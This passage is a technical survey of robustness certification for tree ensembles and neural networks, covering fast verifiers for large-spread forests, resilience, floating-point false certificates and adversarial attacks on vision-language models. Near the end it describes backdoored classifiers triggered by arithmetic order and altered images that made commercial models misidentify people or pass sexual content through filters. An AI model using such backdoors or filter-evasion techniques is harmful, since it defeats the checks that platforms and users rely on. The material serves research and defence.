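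Groot, a newer form of robust splitting, finds the best split at each node without the earlier approximation and still needs constant time per candidate. It comes within two points of the provably robust stumps in about a thousandth of the training time. The ordinary forest did far worse than the 10% target implies, perhaps because the forests in the two experiments had different settings.

Robust training isn't always necessary. On the income data, an ordinary forest with well-chosen settings had 85% clean and 84% robust accuracy, and no method exceeded 85% on either measure. High robust accuracy can also be misleading on data like these. According to the study, a model can easily gain robustness by predicting the majority class most of the time, because an attack can't change a prediction that is the same for every input.

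Research on robust trees has used tabular data from the start, and some of it still uses images, so one study without images does not show that the whole field has moved to tabular data. Most of the datasets that Chen and colleagues used in 2019 were tabular. Andriushchenko and Hein described their method as suited mainly to such data, but included images because the certified networks they wanted to compare against had no established tabular benchmarks. Devos and colleagues tested their multi-class verifier on handwritten digits in 2024.

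For the forests trained by Groot and robust splitting, verification now takes 10 to 100 times as long as training. Anyone tuning a model for robustness has to verify each candidate before choosing the next settings, so this delay recurs throughout development.

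## Tree ensembles built so that verification is fast

One way to avoid slow verification is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, call this approach verifiable learning. Certified training applies the same idea to neural networks, but a verifier can still run out of time on a network trained that way. Calzavara and colleagues instead define a class of tree ensembles for which exact verification always takes polynomial time, although the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general. (The claim in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that nobody has designed a method for low verification time does not take this work into account.)

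### When attacks on separate trees add up

The 2023 study covers forests with an odd number of trees that choose between two classes by majority vote. Checking a single tree is easy, but in an ordinary forest it can be misleading to check each tree separately and count how many the attacker can fool.

Suppose three trees test the same feature, with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The input's value is 11, all three trees classify it correctly, and the attacker may change the value by up to 2, to anything from 9 to 13. Lowering it to 10 fools the first tree, raising it above 12 fools the second, and the third threshold is out of reach. Counting the trees that can be fooled gives two of three, a majority, but no single value fools both, so the forest is robust.

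The thresholds 12 and 17 cannot cause this problem because they are 5 apart and the attacker's whole range is 4 wide. From a starting value of 14, the attacker can cross only the threshold at 12. From 16, the attacker can cross only the one at 17, and from 15, the attacker can cross neither.

An ensemble is large-spread for a budget ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart. An attacker who changes a feature by at most ε can cross only thresholds within ε of its original value, and any two of these are at most 2ε apart. In a large-spread ensemble, they must therefore belong to the same tree, so changing any one feature of an input can affect at most one tree.

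The smallest changes that fool different trees therefore affect different features. Adding them gives a change that fools all those trees at once. Conversely, any change that fools several trees splits into separate parts, one for each tree.

### From single trees to the whole forest

The verifier, called CARVE, uses this property. For a forest of m trees with N nodes in total, it works as follows:

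1. Classify the unaltered input. If the answer is wrong, the forest is not robust on it.
2. Walk through each tree and record the size of the smallest change within the budget that reaches a leaf with the wrong label, if there is one. (The size is zero if the tree is already wrong.)
3. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have such a leaf, the forest is robust on this input.
4. Otherwise, sort the recorded sizes, take the (m + 1)/2 smallest and compute the size of the combined change. The forest is robust exactly when that size is larger than ε.

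The walk takes time proportional to N and the sorting takes time proportional to m log m, so the total is O(N + m log m). The number of features does not appear in this bound because CARVE never needs to construct the combined change. The individual changes affect different features, so CARVE can compute the combined size from their sizes. The combined size is the largest individual size in the l∞ norm, the sum of the sizes in l1, and the square root of the sum of their squares in l2.

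Suppose the smallest changes that fool each of three trees are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, each to a different feature. An attacker has to fool two trees, and the smallest combined change that does so has size 0.4 in l∞, 0.5 in l2 and 0.7 in l1. If the change can be at most 0.45, the attack succeeds in l∞ but not in the other two norms.

For l∞ attacks, the last step is unnecessary, because if every recorded change is within the budget, so is the largest. A large-spread forest is therefore robust exactly when the attacker can fool fewer than half of its trees by attacking each one separately. The count that was misleading for the thresholds 10, 12 and 17 is exact here.

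### Growing a large-spread forest

Ordinary training does not produce such forests, because trees tend to reuse the most informative features, often with identical thresholds. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues examined, every pair of trees violated the condition, so picking out a compatible set of trees would fail.

Even when a forest contains compatible trees, deciding whether it has a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. The proof turns a graph into a forest with one tree per node, in which two trees share a feature exactly when the graph has no edge between their nodes. All thresholds are equal, so a set of trees is large-spread only if no two share a feature. Such a set corresponds to a clique in the graph, and finding a clique of a given size is a standard NP-hard problem.

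The training program, LSE, therefore uses a heuristic and also moves thresholds:

1. Grow an ordinary random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed.
2. Start the new ensemble with one tree, chosen at random.
3. Add the remaining tree that conflicts with the new ensemble on the fewest features.
4. Wherever two thresholds are too close, lower the smaller one and raise the larger one by the same random amount, between 0.5ε and 1.5ε. This can create new conflicts, so repeat the step, up to a limit of 100 or 500 rounds.
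5. If conflicts remain, discard the tree. Continue from step 3 until the ensemble is large enough or no trees are left.

Moving a threshold changes which inputs reach which leaf, but the program does not retrain the leaves, so accuracy can suffer. Each new tree also makes it harder to add another. LSE can therefore divide the features into up to six groups, build a smaller ensemble on each group and merge them. Trees from different groups share no features, so they cannot conflict, but each tree can then use only some of the features.

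The perturbation budget ε limits how many trees can test the same pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 0.015 up to 34 trees can share a pixel. At ε = 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, thresholds in different trees would have to lie more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could share one.

Training 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest budgets tested took 137 seconds on handwritten digits. Training times ranged from 13 seconds on malware data to 31 minutes on web spam, where useful thresholds lie close together.

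### What the restriction costs

Calzavara and colleagues tested four tasks with two classes each: telling handwritten 2s from 6s, T-shirts from dresses, malware from harmless software, and spam web pages from ordinary ones. These are the l∞ results for forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, at the largest budget for each task:

| Task | ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary / large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
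|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 0.015 | 99% / 99% | 67 ± 5% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt vs dress | 0.015 | 96% / 92% | 51 ± 1% | 89% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% / 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% / 85% | 81% | 82% |

The figures for large-spread forests are exact. A range for an ordinary forest means SILVA, the interval-based verifier, left some inputs undecided after one second each.

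On the digits, the restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy, and robust accuracy rose by at least 22 points. Calzavara and colleagues regard this gain as a by-product. In an ordinary forest, changing one pixel can cross the same threshold in many trees, whereas in a large-spread forest the attacker must change a different pixel for each tree. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, because Calzavara and colleagues chose LSE's settings based on the average of accuracy and robustness on held-out data.

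The budget of 0.015 is small, though, at just under four grey levels. On the same pair of digits, the boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained for robustness had an exact robust accuracy of 96.2% at a budget of 0.3, twenty times as large. The large-spread condition mainly makes verification fast, and robust training does far more to make trees robust.

On the malware data, the large-spread forest misclassified 12% of the test set, compared with 2% for the ordinary forest. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.005, the large-spread forest's clean accuracy was still only 89%, and its robust accuracy was just one point higher than the ordinary forest's. An ordinary forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 4 reached 88% clean accuracy, so the large-spread restriction cancelled the benefit of using more and deeper trees.

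On web spam, the large-spread forest lost nine points of clean accuracy and gained one point of robust accuracy. The ordinary forest relied partly on features whose values cluster near zero. The large-spread forest gave more weight to features with widely scattered values, which are harder to attack but were less informative here.

### The timing comparison with SILVA

For the digit task at ε = 0.015, Calzavara and colleagues also compared the two verifiers on the whole test set of about 4,200 images. Each tool had at most 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image.

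| Verifier | Forest verified | Total time | Peak memory | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVA | ordinary | 14,448 s | 64 GB | 190 |
| CARVE | large-spread | 129 s | 0.03 GB | 0 |

CARVE was 112 times faster than SILVA and took about 0.03 seconds per image. The 190 undecided images may account for most of SILVA's total running time, since at 60 seconds each they would have taken 11,400 seconds. SILVA left 434 images undecided with a limit of one second per image and 166 with a limit of three minutes, and those 166 were still undecided after ten minutes each.

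However, the two tools verified different forests. CARVE gives correct answers only for large-spread ensembles, so the ratio of 112 measures the effect of changing both the model and the verifier, and does not show how long SILVA would take on the large-spread forest. The comparison is still useful for choosing between the two complete procedures, which is how Calzavara and colleagues present it. Neither this study nor their later one on boosted trees includes Veritas, Devos and colleagues' verifier for arbitrary tree ensembles, so the advantage over the best alternative could be smaller.

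CARVE also handles other norms. With the same numerical budget of 0.015, the large-spread digit forest had a robust accuracy of 95% against l2 attacks and 97% against l1 attacks. These attacks are much weaker, because an l1 budget of 0.015 allows a total change of less than four grey levels across the image.

### Boosted trees and the attacker's knapsack

In a majority vote, every fooled tree counts the same, so the attacker picks the trees that take the smallest perturbation to fool. A boosted ensemble instead adds up the trees' scores, so some trees affect the result more than others. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to boosted ensembles.

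They give the example of a tree that tests two features. An input with the values 9.1 and 0.1 belongs to the negative class and gets a score of 0.2, which the attacker wants to raise. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the score to 0.3, while adding 5 to the second raises it to 0.8. The second change raises the score six times as much but uses five times as much of the budget, and the attacker might do better by making the first change and using the 4 units saved on other trees.

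This is a knapsack problem, like the one for stumps under a limited total budget. Each leaf the attacker can reach is an item whose value is the gain in score and whose weight is the change needed to reach it. The attacker can choose at most one leaf per tree. The verifier computes the largest total gain Γ that fits within the budget. For an input of the negative class, the ensemble is robust exactly when its score plus Γ stays below the decision threshold. For the positive class, the score minus Γ must not fall below that threshold.

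An l∞ budget gives every feature its own allowance, so choosing one item does not reduce the budget for the others. The attacker can take the best reachable leaf in every tree, and the verifier adds up the gains in time proportional to N. This sum is the tree-by-tree bound from the earlier sections, and it is exact here because the large-spread condition removes conflicts between trees.

In the earlier three-tree example, the two thresholds on pixel a are 0.1 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for budgets below 0.05. The simple bound became too pessimistic only for budgets above 0.05.

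For l0, l1 and l2 attacks, exact verification stays NP-hard even for large-spread boosted ensembles. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to exactly a target. For example, the numbers 3, 5 and 8 would give three stumps, each on its own feature. Each stump scores 0 up to a threshold equal to its number, and scores that number above the threshold. Every feature starts at 0.25. The attacker has an l1 budget equal to the target and needs a total score of at least the target.

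If the target is 11, the attacker can cross the thresholds at 3 and 8. This takes a total perturbation only slightly larger than 2.75 + 7.75 = 10.5 and gives a score of exactly 11. If the target is 10, the smallest perturbation that gives a score of at least 10 is larger than 10.5, which is over the budget, so the ensemble is robust. In general, an attack succeeds only if some of the numbers add up to exactly the target. A fast verifier would therefore solve the subset sum problem.

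Calzavara and colleagues handle these norms with a table of the attacker's best gain for each budget, much as Wang and colleagues did for ordinary ensembles. The running time is pseudo-polynomial: it grows with the numerical size of the budget after conversion to whole units. Each extra decimal place of precision makes the table ten times longer. Rounding in the attacker's favour saves time, but the verifier then fails to certify some robust inputs.

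The table is much smaller in the l0 case because the budget is usually only a few features. An l0 attacker can set a feature to any value, so no distance between thresholds is enough, and the trees of a large-spread ensemble cannot share any features.

Training also differs from that of the 2023 method. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. Once a tree has used a threshold on a feature, the modified program bars later trees from using thresholds on that feature that would violate the condition. It does not move thresholds after training, and later trees can correct errors the restriction causes in earlier ones. The program may run out of permitted splits and stop early.

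### Results for boosted ensembles

The experiments on boosted ensembles used the same two image tasks and web spam. This table shows the results at the largest budgets, but includes only one task for l1. A range means that the verifier for the ordinary ensemble (SILVA for l∞, an integer program for the others) reached its 10-second limit on some inputs.

| Task | Attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary / large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
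|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | l∞, 0.015 | 97% / 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| MNIST | l∞, 0.03 | 99% / 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Web spam | l∞, 0.0008 | 99% / 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | any 3 pixels | 97% / 96% | 86% | 85% |
| MNIST | any 3 pixels | 99% / 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| Web spam | any 3 features | 99% / 96% | unknown | 79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | l1, 0.15 | 97% / 96% | 72% | 66% |

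For l∞ attacks, the restriction no longer measurably reduces accuracy. On MNIST, the large-spread ensemble is also more robust than the ordinary one could be. On the other two tasks, its robust accuracy falls within the range possible for the ordinary ensemble, so the ordinary ensemble could be just as robust.

In the last row, the large-spread ensemble is clearly less robust than the ordinary one. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the large-spread model being noticeably smaller. They tuned both kinds of model for accuracy alone to keep the comparison fair, and suggest that tuning for robustness too would avoid the problem. Fast verification makes this practical, because one can verify every candidate model before choosing among them.

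A timing test on 500 inputs compared large-spread ensembles with ordinary ones that had the same number of trees and nodes. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.015, SILVA took 3,448 seconds for the ordinary ensemble, while the new tool, CARVE-GBM, took 4 seconds for the large-spread one. On web spam at ε = 0.0008, the times were 2,142 and 4 seconds. When the attacker could change a few web spam features to any value, the integer program took 902 seconds and CARVE-GBM took 2.

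On MNIST, however, SILVA was at least as fast, taking 1 to 4 seconds compared with 3 to 13 for CARVE-GBM. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. In the 2023 study, digits were the task on which SILVA failed for 190 images, so the difficulty must depend on the particular ensemble and not just on the dataset. The large-spread condition guarantees a short running time in advance, at least for l∞ attacks, whereas SILVA may be fast on one ensemble and extremely slow on another.

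In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues compared boosted and voting ensembles directly, again with 101 trees. On web spam at ε = 0.0006, boosting raised clean accuracy from 85% to 97% and robust accuracy from 82% to 96%, so most of the accuracy lost on that task was due to the voting forests and the way LSE trained them, not to the large-spread condition. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.015, clean accuracy rose from 92% to 97%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, from 89% to 88%. The researchers did not repeat the malware test, where the voting forest had lost the most accuracy.

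They also applied the method to spam accounts and spam links on Twitter, with limits on the attacker that suit such data better than a norm ball. For example, one property requires that changing any one easily manipulated feature to any value moves the score by no more than a set amount. The ensembles satisfied all three properties on every test input, and clean accuracy was at most two points below that of ordinary boosted trees. Verifying a property took at most 12 seconds, even for the 63,401 links. These properties limit how far the score can move, so an input whose score is close to the decision threshold could still change class.

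## What a valid certificate does not cover

Anyone who relies on a certificate in practice assumes that attackers will keep to the changes it covers, that later inputs will resemble the tested ones, that the deployed program computes the function in the proof, and that every image in the allowed set really shows the same thing. Any of these assumptions can fail while the proof is correct. (Two smaller caveats concern the methods themselves: smoothing certificates have a small chance of being false, and pairwise checks of multi-class trees can report targeted attacks that do not exist.)

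### Changes outside the ball

Suppose a handwritten "1" is a white bar, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. People would hardly notice, but the change has size 1 in l∞ and √40 ≈ 6.3 in l2. An l∞ certificate at the common MNIST budget of 0.3 therefore does not cover the shifted digit. A small rotation has the same effect along the edges of the strokes.

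A printed sticker makes an even larger change. One that covers 50×50 pixels takes up 5% of an ImageNet picture. If it changes each of the 7,500 color values in that area by 0.5, the change has an l2 size of 43, while the largest smoothing radius in the ImageNet results above was 3. Zhang and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, point out that attackers can often succeed with stickers and other simple methods without trying to hide them.

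The best remedy is to certify against the changes one expects. A rotation depends on one number, the angle. To cover all angles from −10° to 10°, a program can divide the range into 200 steps of 0.1°, compute the lowest and highest value each pixel takes within each step, and pass the 200 boxes to a verifier. Interval bounds for networks accept any such box, and so do the clique-based method and SILVA for trees. If all 200 proofs succeed, no angle in the range changes the decision. Each box also contains many images that no rotation produces, so the verifier may return "unknown" even when the classifier is robust to every rotation in the range.

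A defence called derandomized smoothing, which needs no random samples, limits how much a sticker can influence the classification. For example, take a 28×28 digit and classify 28 vertical strips separately, each 4 columns wide, with one strip starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. The class with the most votes wins. A sticker 5 columns wide touches at most 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 strips, so it can move at most 8 votes from the winner to a rival. If the winner has 20 votes and the runner-up has 3, the worst result is 12 to 11, which leaves the decision unchanged. Any lead of more than 16 votes is a certificate, whatever is printed on the sticker and wherever it goes. This method reduces accuracy because each vote comes from a classifier that uses only a seventh of the image. The certificate also covers only stickers up to the stated width, and not rotations.

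### Inputs that nobody tested

Certified accuracy is measured on the images in a test set. If a verifier certifies image x at radius ε, the classifier gives the same answer on every image z within ε of x. But an attacker who starts from z and changes it by up to ε can end up more than ε from x, where the certificate does not apply.

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a decision tree that uses two features. The paper evaluates the tree on two test sets of ten points each, with the points in one set lying close to those in the other. The tree's accuracy is 90% on both sets, but its robust accuracy is 70% on the first and 40% on the second, because more points in the second set happen to lie near a threshold.

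The proposed remedy is a stricter measure called resilience. A classifier is stable on a point if no allowed attack changes its answer there. It is resilient on x if it is robust on x and also stable on every point in a chosen neighbourhood of x. Suppose the threshold is 5, the attacker can move a value by 0.75 and the neighbourhood extends 0.5 in each direction. The classifier is robust on a test value of 4, since the attacker can raise it only to 4.75. It isn't resilient there, because the attacker can raise a neighbour at 4.4 to 5.15, which crosses the threshold.

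When the neighbourhood and the attacker's set are balls in the same norm, resilience is robustness at the sum of the two radii, here 1.25. The neighbourhood is connected and the answer can't change within the attacker's radius of any point in it, so the answer is the same throughout the larger ball. Resilience therefore reduces the dependence on the test set but does not remove it.

To measure how much the choice of test set matters, Calzavara and colleagues replaced every test point with a random neighbour and repeated this 100 times. For an ordinary ensemble of seven trees on diabetes data, robust accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%, compared with 64.9% on the original test set. Across all their datasets and models, robust accuracy varied by up to 7 points and clean accuracy by at most 4.

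A lower bound on resilience comes from finding a part of the input space where the ensemble is stable and checking which neighbourhoods lie inside it. The worst of the random neighbours gives an upper bound. For five ordinary trees on the sensorless dataset, robust accuracy was 97.8%, and resilience was between 91.2% and 91.8%.

Resilience can even reverse a ranking. On breast cancer data, with single trees of depth 5, the two bounds met:

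| Tree | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Robust training | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

Robust training presumably placed the thresholds just beyond where an attacker could move the training records. A slightly different patient record could be closer to a threshold and therefore still be vulnerable.

On data with few features, analyzing the input space took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17. The analysis ran into difficulties in preliminary experiments on MNIST, which has 784 features.

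Other researchers study properties that concern every possible input, such as sensitivity, which Naik and colleagues measure with a tool that counts regions. They describe two earlier tools, which search for a single pair of inputs that differ only in the chosen features but have very different scores, and argue that one such pair is little help in understanding the ensemble as a whole. In their small example, two trees divide the input space into nine regions. In one place, crossing a threshold on the chosen feature raises the score from −15 to 70, so if the required gap is 80, there are two sensitive regions, one on each side of the threshold.

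With half an hour and 4 GB of memory per problem, the tool solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, including some on image data, while the best general-purpose counter solved 721. The tool estimated each count to within 10%, with 90% confidence. All regions have equal weight in a count, though, so it can be high because of regions where no real input falls.

In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for glitches, where a model's output changes and then changes back within a small range of inputs. For example, a program might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. This is harder to excuse than a single jump. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Their integer program still handled most of the ensembles they tried, some with up to 1,000 trees, within about an hour and a half.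 It found glitches in almost every model, including one in a breast cancer classifier that three oncologists independently confirmed as an anomaly.

A classifier that gives more than one answer can't be robust on every input, because a small change can push inputs next to the boundary between two answers across it. A more practical approach is to certify each input when it arrives and withhold the answer if the proof fails, much as the Lipschitz-based detectors described earlier do. Leino and colleagues designed networks with an extra output for "no reliable answer". An answer that passes the test can still be wrong, but an attack within ε can't have caused the error.

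### Certificates that fail in the computer

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a number keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. Rounding can cause errors both in the verifier's calculation and in the network being verified.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find false certificates from two verifiers, starting from test images whose brightness they had adjusted. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, then found false certificates for unaltered MNIST images. They moved an image towards the decision boundary in tiny steps until the network's classification changed, measured the distance and ran a verifier on exactly that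 distance. A sound verifier would not certify it, because it includes a known counterexample.

β-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN tool, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a very small network that told 0s from 1s. A verifier based on integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 for an ordinary ten-class network with 100 hidden units. These attacks all succeed at the very edge of the certified ball, and the measured distances were themselves rounded. When Jin and colleagues required the true distance to lie within the radius, which they tested only on linear classifiers, success on MNIST fell from at most 23.24% to at most 0.16%.

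They recommend rounded interval arithmetic. The program stores each number as an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the final radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable substitute, because rounding errors depend on the model and the data. In one example, built with very large inputs, the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

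Ordinary programming mistakes can do far more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues had published with their networks. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary, non-robust digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This leaves the network's answers and its true Lipschitz constant essentially the same, but a bug made the program compute a far smaller constant and report 98.42% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug made the program certify any output in which all the scores were equal, at any radius. An attacker could exploit this without changing the network, by searching for an input that produces such an output.

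They also found a flaw in the design. A Lipschitz certificate needs an upper limit on how much each layer can stretch a vector, but the program estimated this limit by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. For example, if a layer multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4, its true limit is 4. Power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1) gives 3.54, 3.78 and 3.92, and stopping at any of these values makes the certified radius too large. A newer method, Gram iteration, gives 5, 4.28 and 4.05 for the same layer, which are all safe because they are above 4.

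Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and does its arithmetic in exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its own calculation. On an MNIST model, it certified 95.74% of images at an l2 radius of 0.3, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76%. However, the method works only for fairly simple networks. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 35.95% at radius 0.141, while the best unverified result for more advanced networks was 78.1%.

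The specification still described a network that computes with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from this verified program too. For normally trained networks in single precision, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. He also searched at the usual radii and found none. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, he found them at radii up to about 0.009.

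An attacker who supplies the network can do much better. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the output layer subtract the effect again. With exact arithmetic, the two steps almost cancel. In single precision, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. Accuracy was still 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates. (The Dafny specification covers only networks without such added constants, but they do not affect the Lipschitz calculation.)

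Murray's remedy changes the test for a certificate. The correct class's lead must exceed not just L·ε, where L limits how fast that lead can change, but L·ε plus an upper bound on the rounding error anywhere in the ball. An optional step tightens this bound by running the network in double precision and measuring the errors. These are the certified accuracies:

| Dataset, l2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
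|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The new test rejected every certificate that Murray had broken, and took between 2 and 15 milliseconds per image on these three networks. The penalty is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the radius. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program is unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues used a verified program but assumed an idealised network, so neither project yet covers everything.

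Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change a classifier's answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers with a hidden unit that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and an unexpected result triggers a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. One such classifier had 98.11% accuracy on a graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time, and 0.11% when it handled one. Szász and colleagues tested eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations, and every one missed at least two of the backdoors. They suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations in the deployed system and making the verifier follow them exactly.

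Apart from the bug with equal scores, the large failures at ordinary radii required someone to tamper with the network. Such tampering is a serious concern for a buyer who certifies a model from an untrusted source, but much less of one for a developer who trained the model. Trees offer fewer opportunities for it. A voting forest only compares pixel values with thresholds and counts votes, which involves no rounding once the numbers are stored. A boosted ensemble adds up leaf values, so a close result can still depend on rounding.

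### When the decision should change

A classifier can also be too stable. Adding a horizontal bar, 8 pixels long and 2 thick, to the top of the earlier "1" makes it look like a 7. The change affects 16 pixels, so its l2 size is 4. If a verifier certifies the "1" at a radius of 4, it has proved that the classifier calls this 7 a 1. When a classifier ignores a change that alters the true class, researchers call the problem excessive invariance.

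Calzavara and colleagues mention the extreme case of a classifier that gives every image the same answer and is therefore stable everywhere. Certified accuracy reveals this flaw because it counts only correctly classified images. It does not reveal the error of a classifier that still answers "1" after a "1" has been altered into a 7, since the altered image is probably not in the test set and the original counts as a success.

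Two simple facts limit how large ε can usefully be. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance D apart:

- If D is at most ε, a correct certified answer on one image means a wrong answer on the other.
- If D is at most 2ε, the two balls overlap. The classifier can give only one answer in the overlap, so at most one of the images can be both correct and certified.

Once ε is large compared with the distances between enough images of different classes, raising it further lowers the highest certified accuracy that any classifier could reach. A classifier that still scores well at a very large radius may be insensitive to differences that matter.

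Chandra and colleagues give an idea of how often this happens in real data, though not with images. They examined a published tree ensemble near 2,200 test points and found 258 where a change within ε altered the answer. In 35 of these cases, the training data within ε of the test point included both classes, so a classifier that never changed its answer there would have been wrong on at least one example. In 137 cases, all the nearby training examples had the same label, which suggests a real weakness. The other 86 had too few neighbours to tell. Robustness would therefore have been a mistake in about one in five of the cases with enough neighbours to judge.

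A sensible precaution is to measure the distances between training examples of different classes and keep ε below half the smallest. That may still be too large for images, because altering a "1" can produce a 7 that is much closer to it than any 7 in the training set. Someone therefore has to look at images from the edge of the ball to check that they still show the original class. The same caution applies to resilience, which requires stability on neighbours whose true labels are unknown.

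### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. People use them to check whether a news photo is genuine, compare products or decide whether a picture breaks a platform's rules. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, an altered image looks normal to a person, but the model interprets it as something the attacker has chosen. The model then gives a confident answer that fits the attacker's choice rather than the image the person sees.

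In hundreds of attempts to make commercial models misidentify people or to get sexual content past filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the model follows its rules correctly for the image it perceives. The attacks are limited, since even complete control over what a model perceives would not make one with access to current news announce a death that never happened. But an attacker who also writes the question can still mislead readers. Suppose people see an image as a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, while the model perceives it as a photo of a living one. If the question is "who is it?", the model correctly names the person in the photo, and its answer seems to name the dead person.

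None of the certification methods described so far covers a system that answers in free text, as such systems are normally used. A certificate needs a fixed set of possible decisions, and a free-text answer has no obvious equivalent of "the same class". Size is also an obstacle for verifiers that track every unit. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit can be much larger, but designers have to include the limit from the start, so this method can't certify an existing commercial model.

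Randomized smoothing could in principle certify a narrower use, in which a platform always asks the same question, such as whether an image is allowed, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The model and question together then form an ordinary two-class classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies without knowledge of the weights. But the platform would need thousands of model runs per image, and the guarantee would be small. If the noise has σ = 0.5 and the model outputs "no" with probability 0.99, the certified l2 radius is 1.16. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 8 grey levels has an l2 size of 12.2, more than ten times that radius. Zhang and colleagues call the robustness of these models "largely unsolved" and advise treating their answers about images with great scepticism.
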